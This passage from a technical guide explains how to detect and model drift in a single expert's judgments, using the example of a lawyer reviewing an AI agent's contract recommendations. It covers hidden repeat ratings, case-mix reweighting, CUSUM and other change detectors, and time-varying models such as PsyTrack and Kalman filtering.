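The developer should also spread the repeats over several weeks. If the lawyer judges all 40 on one irritable afternoon, her mood may push her verdicts in the same direction, in which case they can't be treated as independent coin tosses. In *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, Gupta and Brody (2022) simulated a decision-maker that learned nothing but whose threshold wandered slowly at random. Its choices resembled those of someone learning from each outcome.

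With more than two possible verdicts, such as sign, sign with edits, or return, the Stuart-Maxwell test replaces McNemar's. *Psychometric characterization of the obstetric communication assessment tool for medical education* uses it to check whether one rater scores systematically higher or lower than another, and it works equally well for comparing one rater at two times.

### Choosing the old cases

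The coin-toss reasoning fails if the developer chooses old clauses by their verdicts. Suppose the developer takes 20 signed and 20 returned clauses, because returns are rare and interesting. More than half of the clauses she returned in her first year had none of the listed faults, and she would probably sign them on a second reading. Even with a fixed standard, she would now sign about 13 of the 20 returned clauses and return about 3 of the 20 signed ones. McNemar's test then gives p = 0.02, which wrongly suggests that she has become more lenient. A random sample of 40 would contain about 33 signed and 7 returned clauses, with four or five changes expected in each direction.

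Donoghue and Sgammato found the same problem in simulations of exam marking (*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, 2025). When they took an equal number of old exam papers from each score, the usual paired tests raised far too many false alarms. Samples that matched the original distribution of scores kept false alarms under control. However, such samples contain few papers with rare scores, and a supervisor may need those papers to find out what has gone wrong.

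The researchers' remedy is to compare the new repeats with repeats from the first period, separately for each original score. If the lawyer had signed 12 of 20 returned clauses on a second reading during her first year, signing 13 of 20 now would not suggest that her standard had changed. With this comparison, false alarms averaged about 2% or less, regardless of how the researchers had chosen the papers. The developer has to plan ahead and collect the first-year repeats during that year.

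Without early repeats, the developer can reweight the results so that each original verdict counts in proportion to its share of the old record. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, show that reweighting gives agreement rates and t-statistics the correct expected values, but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid.

The same caution applies to the two pathologists who regraded their own slides. Their ten upgrades and two downgrades give p = 0.039 in McNemar's test, but that figure is valid only if the 38 specimens were a fair sample of everything they had graded.

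### Memory and the gap between readings

If the lawyer recognises a clause and remembers signing it, she may sign it again to be consistent. The test then understates her inconsistency and her drift. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* recommends showing images in a different random order each time and, where possible, leaving seven weeks between viewings. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, the researchers waited more than six months before neuroradiologists reread the same scans, citing an earlier study in which readers clearly recognised images after a short period. The review *Validation of digital microscopy* reports gaps in pathology ranging from a few days to many months.

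These recommendations concern medical images. The lawyer would probably forget a routine clause sooner and remember a bizarre one for years. Her standard could also change during a long gap, which is a problem for the repeats meant to measure her inconsistency within the first period. Seven weeks seems a reasonable compromise for these repeats.

*Validation of digital microscopy* also advises giving the expert the same information at each reading. The lawyer made her first-year decisions without an agent, so she should see the repeated contracts without the agent's recommendation. Dates are harder to handle, because a date before the court ruling could reveal that the contract is a repeat or lead her to apply the old law.

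### Measurements from 2026

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats to check whether two researchers' taste drifted. The researchers labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 early items appeared again later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67.

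Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first researcher moved three uses into "annoying" and four out of it (p = 1), and the second moved two in and none out (p = 0.5). These results are only weak evidence of stability, because two changes can never give a p-value below 0.5, and seven are significant only if they all go in the same direction. So 80 repeats may be too few when the verdict being studied is rare.

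The first researcher also felt they were becoming more annoyed as the work went on. Their rate of "annoying" labels did not rise overall across the 1,000 items, although it was higher in another set labelled later. An expert's sense of having changed is therefore a reason to test for drift, but it is not reliable enough to replace the test.

One part of an expert's judgment can be much steadier than another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert read and labeled each myth three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Chance-corrected agreement between readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions. The expert had designed the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain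 the difference.

The expert's changes also had a pattern. In two of the myths, about twice as often as chance would predict, one reading began a function one step earlier or later than another reading did. These shifts went both ways, so a pattern alone is not enough to establish drift. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and there was only one expert, so it may not hold for others.

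High agreement between a person's repeated ratings doesn't rule out drift either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and every new rating was within one point of the first. That is good consistency, but the result would look the same if everyone had become one point harsher. *Reliability of Listener Judgments of Infant Vocal Imitation* measures consistency by correlating each listener's ratings across five rounds, and separately tests whether the distribution of ratings shifted between rounds.

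Even a huge gap between two ratings of the same thing need not mean a change of standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses on a 100-point scale. They picked out 44 cases where someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and classified them by likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| No real preference to measure | 25 (57%) |
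| A preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) |
| Misreading or confusion about the task | 4 (9%) |
| A real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) |

One person rated a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as balanced or evasive. The lawyer probably has views on most liability clauses, but some can also be read in two ways, and she may switch between readings without changing her standard.

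The percentages describe only ratings that were far apart, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. The researchers inferred the causes largely from the content of each exchange. Their scheme has no category for someone who has permanently changed their mind, so they could not have identified drift.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely three annotators agreed on the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The drop does not show that any annotator's standard drifted, because the study compared labels from different people and nobody labelled the same tweet twice for the comparison. The longer gaps were also more common in later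 batches, when the annotators had university deadlines.

### Correcting for a changed case mix

Watching the overall rejection rate takes less of an expert's time than hidden repeats, but that rate can change even when the expert's standard hasn't. In the first section, tougher suppliers alone raised it from 18% to 30%.

A change in case mix can also hide drift or reverse its apparent direction. Suppose low caps become more common while the lawyer's threshold θ rises from 2 to 2.8:

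| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clauses with a low cap | 10% | 30% |
| Returned, if the cap is low | 73% | 55% |
| Returned, if nothing is wrong | 12% | 6% |
| Returned, all clauses | 18% | 21% |
| Returned, reweighted to the first-year mix | 18% | 11% |

The raw rate suggests that she has become slightly stricter, but comparing like with like shows that she has become more lenient about both kinds of clause. To sum this up in one number, the developer can multiply this year's return rate for each kind of clause by last year's share of that kind:

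0.10 × 55% + 0.90 × 6% = 11%

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a kind of clause nearly disappears. If a kind that made up 40% of last year's clauses turns up only five times this year, those five verdicts carry 40% of the weight in the reweighted rate. Reweighting removes only the arithmetic effect of the changed mix. If a fault has become rare and her threshold has moved in response, the reweighted rate will still show the shift, as it should.

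In the "rather than" labels, the second batch contained a larger share of uses from 2026 papers, which the researchers found annoying far more often than uses from 2019 papers. Leaving aside 100 uses from papers that relied heavily on the phrase, the first researcher's rate of "annoying" labels rose from about 7% to 10%. On the 2026 uses alone, the rate was 11.5% in the first batch and 11.6% in the second, so most of the rise came from the changed mix of papers.

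On the 2026 uses alone, the second researcher's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, so a change in the share of old papers can't explain the rise. The hidden repeats could not have detected this shift, because each repeat came from the same batch as its original and the rate rose between batches.

### A feature missing from the record

Like-for-like comparison works only for features that somebody recorded. Suppose the lawyer has always been stricter about contracts that serve hospital clients, and returns half of the clauses in them that have none of the three listed faults. The record doesn't say which client a contract serves. When hospital work grows from nothing to a quarter of the total, her return rate for apparently faultless clauses rises to

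0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 50% = 21%

The expert's standard is the same, but the mix of cases has changed in a way that the record doesn't capture. The developer sees her sending back the same kind of clause almost twice as often and wrongly concludes that she has become stricter.

Zamaraeva and colleagues used a method that can reveal a missing feature. Their two researchers never saw which paper a phrase came from, but the second researcher's "annoying" labels still clustered by paper. That researcher's labels produced 24 same-paper pairs of annoying uses, compared with an average of 6.4 when the labels were shuffled at random. The first researcher's labels produced 11 pairs, compared with 8.6 expected, which could easily be chance. The second researcher's labels also correlated with how often the whole paper used the phrase, which neither researcher could see from the passage on the screen.

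The lawyer's developer could look up the clients in the billing system and run the same test on clauses that look alike in the record. If the returns cluster by client, the model should include the client, or at least something correlated with the client. The developer can then check whether the lawyer's return rate has changed for each client.

Hidden repeats avoid the problem as long as the lawyer can see who the client is both times, because she is then judging the same clause for the same client. If the developer removes the names to disguise the repeats, she will judge hospital contracts like any others and will seem to have become more lenient.

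## Detecting a change from the stream of corrections

Hidden repeats take up the lawyer's time, so the developer can't run them every week. But she is already correcting clauses, and after each correction the developer can check whether corrections have become frequent enough to raise an alarm that her standard may have changed. The *detection delay* is the number of cases between a change and the alarm. A *false alarm* is one raised when her standard hasn't changed. For any given test, a shorter delay means more false alarms.

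### What to monitor

The simplest signal is the correction rate. Each recommendation the lawyer overrules counts as 1 and each one she accepts as 0. Like the rejection rate, it can rise because of a change in case mix alone, such as when she gets more of the clauses on which the agent was never reliable. Hospitals use similar tests to track surgeons' results, and the mix of patients can significantly alter how often those tests give false alarms, according to *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*.

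Monitoring the learned model's prediction error partly solves this. The error is y − p̂, where y is 1 if she returns the clause and 0 if she signs it, and p̂ is the model's probability that she returns it. For a clause with a low cap, p̂ is 0.73, so the error is 0.27 when she returns it and −0.73 when she signs it. While her standard stays the same, these errors average zero however many low caps arrive. A run of positive errors suggests that she has become stricter.

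As with hidden repeats, looking at one feature at a time keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. It also gives a stronger signal. After the ruling, the lawyer's return rate on clauses that lack only the data-breach exception rises by 76 percentage points. These clauses make up 30% of her work, so her overall return rate rises by only 23 points.

### The CUSUM test

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, comes from industrial inspection. The developer chooses the old rate θ₀, a new rate θ₁ worth catching, and an alarm level h. Each case then adds an amount w to a running sum S, which starts at zero:

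w = ln(θ₁/θ₀) for a correction

w = ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) for an acceptance

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + w)

The procedure raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches h. Because Sₜ can't fall below zero, a long period with few corrections doesn't build up a deficit that later corrections would have to offset.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the lawyer corrects 10% of the agent's recommendations before the ruling and 25% after it. Each correction adds ln(0.25/0.10) = 0.916, and each acceptance adds ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.182. Before the ruling the average step is −0.07, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Afterwards it is

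0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 ≈ 0.09

At that pace, it takes roughly 32 cases to reach an alarm level of 3. A cluster of corrections can reach it much sooner, because four corrections with three acceptances among them add up to 3.12.

Dividing 3 by the average step ignores the floor at zero, which shortens the delay a little. Allowing for the floor gives these averages:

| Alarm level | Cases to detect the change | Cases between false alarms | False alarms per 1,000 clauses |
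|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 34 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 108 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 376 | 3 |
| 4 | 37 | about 1,000 | 1 |

The lawyer reviews about 1,000 clauses a year. Lowering the level from 3 to 2 triggers the alarm 10 clauses sooner, or two to three working days, but adds six or seven false alarms a year. The lower level looks worse for her, though it might suit someone whose agent can do serious damage in two days.

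*Ultimate limits for quickest quantum change-point detection* (2022) explains the pattern in the table. The delay is about the alarm level h divided by the average step after the change, while the time between false alarms grows roughly as eʰ. In its example, a coin's chance of heads rises from 20% to 25%. The average step is 0.0074, so even with an alarm level of 6, detection takes about 800 tosses. At the lawyer's pace, detecting a change that small would take nearly ten months.

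*Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains, in its account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, that no test has the shortest detection delay for every possible moment of change. Lorden therefore compared tests by their worst-case delay. By that measure, CUSUM is the best possible test if the developer knows the correction rates before and after the change.

In *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) simulated how CUSUM performs when the developer misjudges the rates before and after a change. With the correct rates, and about one false alarm per 500 cases, CUSUM detected a rise from 10% to 20% after 44 cases on average. When they set both rates ten points too high, it took 497 cases. The test was treating 20% as normal, so its alarms were false alarms rather than detections of the rise.

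### Tests that estimate the old rate

The *Page-Hinkley test* uses the average so far in place of θ₀. In the form that *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (2013) gives, the statistic is

mₜ = Σ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), summed over cases 1 to t

where xᵢ is 1 for a correction and 0 for an acceptance, x̄ᵢ is the mean of the first i cases, and δ is a rise small enough to ignore. The alarm sounds when mₜ exceeds its own lowest value so far by more than a chosen λ.

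If the average stayed at 10%, setting δ = 0.066 and λ = 2.73 would make this test equivalent to the CUSUM test above with an alarm level of 3. But the average includes the new cases, so it moves with them. If the correction rate climbs steadily from the first case, the average rises half as much. The statistic then does not tend to grow until the rate has risen by twice δ, from 10% to about 23%.

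*ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither an old rate nor a new one. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that developers don't have to guess how fast change will come. It keeps a window of the last n cases and compares the older n₀ with the newer n₁ for different ways of splitting the window. The alarm sounds if the two correction rates differ by more than

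ε = √(½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/α))

where α controls the risk of a false alarm. ADWIN then discards the older part, so the alarm also gives an estimate of when the change happened.

This cutoff follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent values between 0 and 1. (The survey gives a cutoff smaller by a factor of √2, which the inequality does not support.) The test is slow because the inequality is so general. With α = 0.002, after 1,000 cases at a rate of 10%, the new rate of 25% has to last for about 500 cases before the gap exceeds ε. Even with the survey's smaller cutoff, it would have to last for nearly 200.

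*Bayesian change-point detection* gives the probability of a change. The version that Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe tracks the run length r, which is the number of cases since the last change, and stores a probability for each possible r. The developer first sets H, the chance that a change happens at any given case. When a new case arrives, the program calculates πᵣ, the probability of that outcome judging only by the last r cases. If k of those r cases were corrections, a simple choice for the probability of another is (k + 1)/(r + 2). The update is then

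no change: P(r + 1) ∝ P(r) × πᵣ × (1 − H)

change: P(0) ∝ the sum over all r of P(r) × πᵣ × H

followed by rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the lawyer's rate has long been 10% and the last 40 cases contain 12 corrections. Those 40 outcomes are about 83 times more probable under a new, unknown rate than under the old one. If H is 1/500, the odds of a change exactly 40 cases ago, against no change at all, are still only about 1 to 6. If H is 1/100, they are nearly even. The program repeats this calculation for every other possible starting point and adds up the results, so the total probability of a recent change is higher. That total still depends heavily on H, and a developer with one expert has little evidence for its value.

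Adams and MacKay give no alarm rule. *A novel changepoint detection algorithm* (2008) describes the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm when the evidence for a change passes a threshold. For the lawyer, the threshold could be a 90% probability of a change within the last 100 cases. In *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023), the detector restarts once a later starting point becomes more probable than the original one.

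The method also assumes that the rates before and after a change are unrelated. That suits a sudden break better than slow drift.

### Few cases and many features

A new agent has little history for estimating the rate before a change. Ross and colleagues tried a test that estimates this rate as cases arrive. It took about 56 cases to detect a rise from 10% to 20% when 300 cases had come before the change, but 163 when only 50 had. A change is therefore harder to detect if it happens soon after the expert gets an agent.

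Tracking many features at once multiplies the false alarms. Suppose the developer runs 20 CUSUM tests like the one above, all at level 3. If the tests are independent, one of them gives a false alarm about every 19 cases. Getting back to one false alarm every 376 cases requires a level of about 6, which increases the detection delay from 27 cases to about 60.

A large change on one feature is still easy to detect. On clauses that lack only the data-breach exception, the return rate goes from 12% to 88%, so each return adds 1.99 and each signature subtracts 1.99. An alarm level of 4 catches the change after fewer than four such clauses on average, and gives a false alarm only once in about 600 of them, or two years' worth. This works only if the developer was already recording the feature before the ruling, when the lawyer gave it no weight.

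Slow drift may never set off an alarm. In the worked CUSUM example, the sum tends to rise only if the correction rate is above 16.6%. If the lawyer's rate crept from 10% to 16% and stayed there, only chance would trigger an alarm. Setting θ₁ to 15% would help, but even after a sudden rise to 15%, the sum would take about 245 cases to reach level 3. Frequent retraining makes slow drift even harder to detect, because it keeps adjusting the model to her changing standards and the model's errors stay small. The developer can also keep an unchanged copy of the first-year model and monitor its errors alongside those of the retrained model.

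Sometimes the lawyer's own words reveal a change without any need for statistics. The agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) asks a language model whether feedback indicates a changed preference, using phrases such as "but now" as clues. If she writes "we used to accept this, but since the ruling we don't", one correction is enough. If she writes only "add an exception for data breaches", a model following the prompt's rules would class that as new information rather than a changed preference. She also won't say that she has stopped reading notice periods, because she has hardly noticed it herself.

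*PaperFlow* (2026), a system that recommends research papers, requires more evidence before it changes state. A single click isn't enough. The evidence has to persist and point in a consistent direction, and a cap limits how far any topic's weight can move in one round. These rules protect against stray corrections, but they would also slow the response to a court ruling.

### When silence is not agreement

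The CUSUM calculation treats every acceptance as evidence that the lawyer agrees, but she may not have looked at what she accepted. The survey describes this dilemma for personal assistants in general: if people readily gave feedback on everything, they would not need automatic predictions.

Let v be the share of recommendations she checks and d the share she would disagree with if she checked them all. She then corrects a share v × d. Suppose the ruling raises d from 10% to 25% as a heavy workload cuts v from 100% to 40%. She corrects 10% of recommendations both before (100% × 10%) and after (40% × 25%), so no test of the overall correction rate can reveal the change.

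Partial checking causes trouble even when it is constant. If she always checks half the cases, her correction rate rises from 5% to only 12.5% after the ruling, and the sum in a CUSUM test set for 10% and 25% still tends to fall back to zero. A developer who knows v, the fraction she checks, can fix this by adding ln((1 − 0.25v)/(1 − 0.10v)) to the sum for each acceptance. When v is one half, this is −0.082 instead of −0.182, so after the ruling the sum climbs by about 0.04 a case and takes about 70 cases to reach level 3.

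If the software logs which clauses she opened, the developer can leave out the ones she didn't open. But she may open a clause without reading it, and even a careful reader may accept a draft because the agent proposed it, which a later section discusses. A safer method is to pick a few clauses at random and have her decide them before she sees the recommendation, so that her silence can't distort the result. This method is slow. At five clauses a week, a change from 10% to 25% would take about six weeks to reach level 3.

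A fall in corrections also deserves attention, because with one expert it can mean either that the agent has improved or that the lawyer has stopped checking. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that detectors should respond only to rises in error, since an improvement calls for no action. That makes sense when the true labels arrive whether or not anyone checks, but here they depend on the lawyer checking. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes a two-sided test for surgeons' results, with one sum for rises and another for falls, and the developer could use the same design here.

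### Published comparisons

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare detectors on streams of data with known changes. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets and tuned each one on the datasets they were not testing. In the condition closest to a changed standard, they gave one class of cases a new label:

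| Detector | Recall, sudden change | Recall, gradual change | Precision, gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 58% | 59% | 23% |
| STEPD | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| ADWIN | 47% | 27% | 5% |
| CUSUM | 18% | 11% | 8% |
| Page-Hinkley | 7% | 5% | 5% |

Recall is roughly the share of changes the detector caught, and precision is the share of alarms that were right. STEPD compares a model's recent accuracy with its longer-term accuracy, and SEED similarly compares short-term and long-term statistics. Even these two gave about three false alarms for every correct one when the change was gradual.

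Iovine and colleagues tested 10 detectors with default settings on 16 datasets and found that none was best overall. ADWIN caught the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley gave few false alarms but was slow. DDM, which signals a change when a model's error rate rises about three standard deviations above its lowest level, was also slow.

Detector performance also depended on the model being monitored. On one stream, DDM had the best combined score of three detectors when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, and the worst when it monitored a decision tree. Cerqueira and colleagues report largely stable rankings across five kinds of model, yet on the one dataset they used for that check, Page-Hinkley's combined score for precision and recall ranged from 0 to 0.78. Developers would benefit from testing several detectors on records from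 their own agent before trusting either benchmark's ranking. Neither benchmark included Bayesian change-point detection.

Both benchmarks are also a poor match for one expert. Cerqueira and colleagues used streams of 8,563 to 100,000 cases and allowed a detection delay of 500 to 2,500 cases, which for the lawyer is half a year to two and a half years. They also assumed that the true label arrives immediately after each prediction.

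Drift detectors sometimes miss drift. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting for cloud computing, ADWIN and DDM raised no alarms in any of the four drift scenarios and Page-Hinkley raised one in each, even after tuning. Updating the model every eight steps without a detector gave better forecasts. False alarms can also do harm. *The Window Dilemma* (2026), which argues that drift detection is an ill-posed problem, includes experiments with models that start learning from scratch after each alarm. If the lawyer's agent did the same, a single false alarm would erase what it had learned from a year of decisions.

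None of these comparisons followed one person's judgments. *PEARL* (2026) models individual users, but simulates their drift by reversing their preferences, either at once or over several rounds. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* applies CUSUM to individual surgeons and updates the chart after every operation, but it tracks operating times and complications instead of judgments.

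The closest test on real judgments comes from pathology. *Stability of diagnostic rate in a cohort of 38,813 colorectal polyp specimens* (Bonert, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) followed 15 pathologists over seven years. For five diagnoses, it compared each pathologist's yearly rate with that pathologist's own average. Chance alone would put about 5% of the yearly rates more than two standard deviations from the average. The actual share was 9% for high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells) and 32% for sessile serrated adenoma (a type of polyp). Some pathologists had one unusual year, while others had rates that changed gradually or moved to a new level and stayed there.

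Specimens seem to have been assigned to the pathologists roughly at random, so a change in one pathologist's case mix is an unlikely explanation, although a change in the patients or in the diagnostic criteria could have shifted everyone's rates. The study used a yearly control chart rather than one of the sequential tests above. Nobody knew when, or whether, each pathologist's standard had changed, so the study could not measure detection delay or count false alarms.

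## Models in which the expert's standards vary over time

With a drift detector, the learned model stays unchanged until an alarm. A developer can instead assume that the lawyer's weights are always moving, usually by very little, and re-estimate them after every decision. This gives the developer a path over time for each weight instead of a single number, and there is no alarm level to choose. But the model needs an assumed rate of movement. If the rate is too low, the model adapts late, and if it is too high, the model treats slips as changes in the lawyer's standards.

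### Weights that take a random walk

Neuroscientists train animals over thousands of trials and want to know how an animal's way of deciding changes during training. PsyTrack is a program for this purpose. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, use a logistic model like the lawyer's, but let each weight take a small random step after every decision:

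wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜ, where ηₜ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation q

Each weight has its own step size q. After n decisions, a weight has typically moved q√n from its starting value. After 100 decisions, that distance is 0.2 if q = 0.02 and 2 if q = 0.2. If q is 0 for every weight, the model is the ordinary one with a fixed standard.

The lawyer's three weights and threshold can each take a different value at each of 1,000 clauses, which makes 4,000 unknowns to estimate from only 1,000 verdicts. They can be estimated because the model assumes that each value changes little from one clause to the next. PsyTrack first estimates the step sizes that make the whole record of decisions most probable, averaging over all the paths the weights could have taken. It then finds the most probable path given those step sizes.

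In one experiment, rats heard two sounds and had to go right if the first was louder. At first, one rat's choices depended mostly on the previous trial, including which side it had chosen and which side had been correct. Over 12,500 trials, the model's weights on the previous trial shrank while its weights on the sounds grew. Roy, Bak and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Efficient inference for time-varying behavior during learning* (2018), also fitted it to a person doing the same task and found largely stable weights. This is reassuring, because a model that lets weights change could easily fit changes to noise.

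Calvano, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, fitted PsyTrack to 94,871 choices by 20 gerbils, half of them with hearing damage. The average weight on the sound rose from 0.45 to 2.16 in the healthy animals, but only from 0.13 to 1.3 in those with hearing damage. The two groups did not differ significantly in side preference or in their reliance on the previous choice. Percentage correct would have shown that the animals with hearing damage learned more slowly, but the separate weights also show which part of their decision-making differed.

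A random walk has no home to return to, so its expected distance from the start grows without limit. Gunawan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Evolving Psychological Processes Over Repeated Decisions*, reject it as psychologically implausible for this reason. They prefer an autoregressive model, in which each value is pulled back towards a long-run average μ:

wₜ₊₁ = μ + φ(wₜ − μ) + ηₜ

With φ = 0.99, half of any departure from μ fades within about 69 decisions. This reversion fits the lawyer's busy season, if she starts checking notice periods again in January, but not the court ruling, because the model would keep predicting that she will go back to accepting clauses without a data-breach exception. Gunawan and colleagues found strong evidence for the autoregressive model over smooth trends but did not test it against a random walk.

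### The Kalman gain

The arithmetic of tracking a moving standard is simplest when the standard is a single number. Suppose the lawyer corrects liability caps by writing in the lowest figure she would accept, as a percentage of the contract's annual value. Her figures vary from clause to clause with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the noise variance is R = 100. Her underlying standard moves by about q = 2 points per correction.

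The developer keeps an estimate m of her standard and a variance V that measures how uncertain the estimate is. When she writes in a new figure y, the program calculates

K = (V + q²)/(V + q² + R)

new m = m + K(y − m)

new V = (1 − K)(V + q²)

K, the *Kalman gain*, is the fraction of the gap between the old estimate and her new figure that the update closes. It is large when the estimate is uncertain compared with the noise in one correction. Adding q² at every step keeps the estimate's uncertainty from ever reaching zero.

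If q were 0 and the program started with no prior information about her standard, K would be 1 for the first correction, then 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The estimate would be a plain average, and the hundredth correction would barely move it. With q = 2, K levels off at around 0.18 after about fifteen corrections. From then on, if the estimate is 100% and she writes in 110%, the estimate moves to 101.8%.

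If her standard then jumps from 100% to 110% and stays there, the estimate covers half the distance in about four corrections and nine tenths of it in about twelve. A plain average of 100 old corrections would need another 100 to get halfway. The faster estimate is less accurate when her standard is fixed, with a typical error of about 3 points, compared with 1 point for the average of 100 corrections. A constant gain, like a forgetting factor, gives old corrections steadily less weight.

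Verdicts carry less information than figures, but a similar update works for the logistic model. The program multiplies the prediction error y − p̂ by a gain and adds the result to the weight. The table below applies this update to the court ruling, using clauses that lack only the data-breach exception. The example assumes 300 such clauses before the ruling and keeps everything except w₂ fixed.

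| Step size q per clause | New clauses until the model expects a return | Typical prediction before the ruling (true rate 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10–14% |
| 0.02 | about 60 | 10–14% |
| 0.2 | about 7 | 7–19% |

At 25 such clauses a month, the delays are a year, about ten weeks and just over a week. A small step size has almost no downside here and removes most of the year's delay. The largest step size is much faster, but it makes the predictions swing noticeably even when nothing has changed.

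These results are approximate because the uncertainty about a weight in a logistic model doesn't exactly follow a normal curve. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) compares approximations for a logistic model with an autoregressive term and finds that a mixture of several normal curves is clearly better than one. Error bars based on a single curve are therefore best treated as rough.

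### Estimating today's standard and reconstructing the past

An expert's standard at a given moment can be estimated by *filtering*, which uses only past data, or by *smoothing*, which uses both past and later data. These are the standard names, as given in *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (Schumacher, Schnuerch and colleagues, 2024). An agent that has to recommend something this afternoon is limited to filtering, because it can only use decisions the lawyer has already made. Smoothing is possible for someone investigating when she stopped checking notice periods, since they can also use what she did afterwards.

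*Variational Temporal IRT* (2023) uses smoothing to track students' ability. It estimates ability at each step as a weighted average of the ability at the previous step, the evidence from the current step and a summary of all later evidence. For the lawyer's caps, using later corrections reduces the typical error from 4.3 points to 3.2, if her standard does move by 2 points per correction.

Smoothing can also make a change seem to start too early. If her standard jumps from 100% to 110%, the smoothed estimate for the last correction before the jump is already 104.5%. Roy and colleagues describe a mouse whose side preference seemed to shift just before the experiment's conditions changed, and they attribute most of this apparent anticipation to smoothing. Smoothing the lawyer's decisions could likewise make her seem to have begun demanding data-breach exceptions before the court ruled.

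The distinction also matters for testing. Roy and colleagues compared the rat's actual choices with predictions for held-out trials, and only one of 24 predicted rates fell outside the 95% confidence interval. But they used cross-validation, which fits the model to trials both before and after most of the held-out ones. This tests reconstruction well but is lenient for an agent, which has only earlier trials to predict from. Schumacher and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the last 68 trials of their experiment, predicting each response from the earlier ones and then refitting the model.

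### The expert as a learner

A random walk describes how weights move without explaining why. Hüyük and colleagues' *Inverse Contextual Bandits* attributes the movement to the expert learning what leads to good outcomes. In a *contextual bandit* problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options, sees how the chosen one turns out, and has to learn from this which features matter. The inverse problem is to infer from the choices what the person believed at each point.

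In one model, a true set of weights ρ determines how good each option is. The expert doesn't know ρ but has a belief about it, βₜ, which changes over time. At each decision, the expert draws a set of weights from this belief, tends to choose the option that scores best under them, sees the result and updates the belief. An observer sees the options and the choices, but not the expert's beliefs or how satisfied the expert was with each result.

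The *parametric version* assumes the expert updates the belief by Bayes' rule. In one dimension this is the Kalman calculation with q = 0, so each new case changes the expert's mind less than the one before. The program alternates between sampling the hidden results and beliefs that could have produced the choices, and improving its estimates of ρ and of the expert's initial belief. This version suits a newcomer settling into a job. It fits the lawyer less well, because the ruling changed what she should look for after she had settled in.

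The Gaussian-process version assumes nothing about how the expert learns except that beliefs change smoothly. Its prior is the same random walk as in PsyTrack. Hüyük and colleagues set the step size themselves instead of estimating it from the data. This version recovers how the expert's beliefs changed over time but does not estimate ρ.

They applied the Gaussian-process version to American liver transplants between 1995 and 2020. From 31,059 usable transplants they sampled 2,500, and for each one they compared the patient who received the liver with two others on the waiting list. The model used eight features:

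- blood-type mismatch
- age
- creatinine, which indicates kidney function
- dialysis
- INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots
- life support
- bilirubin, which indicates liver function
- difference in weight between donor and patient

INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000 and gained importance over the following decade. This fits the introduction in 2002 of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease that gives both heavy weight. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Bilirubin is also part of MELD, but its importance did not increase until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues offer possible clinical reasons for the delay, but warn against running the method first and explaining the trends afterwards.

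The data come from a national registry and pool the decisions of many clinicians, whom the model treats as one decision-maker. The curves could have the same shape even if no individual had changed gradually, for example if hospitals had adopted MELD one after another. The curves are therefore evidence about national practice rather than changes in one expert's standards.

### Accuracy on simulated experts

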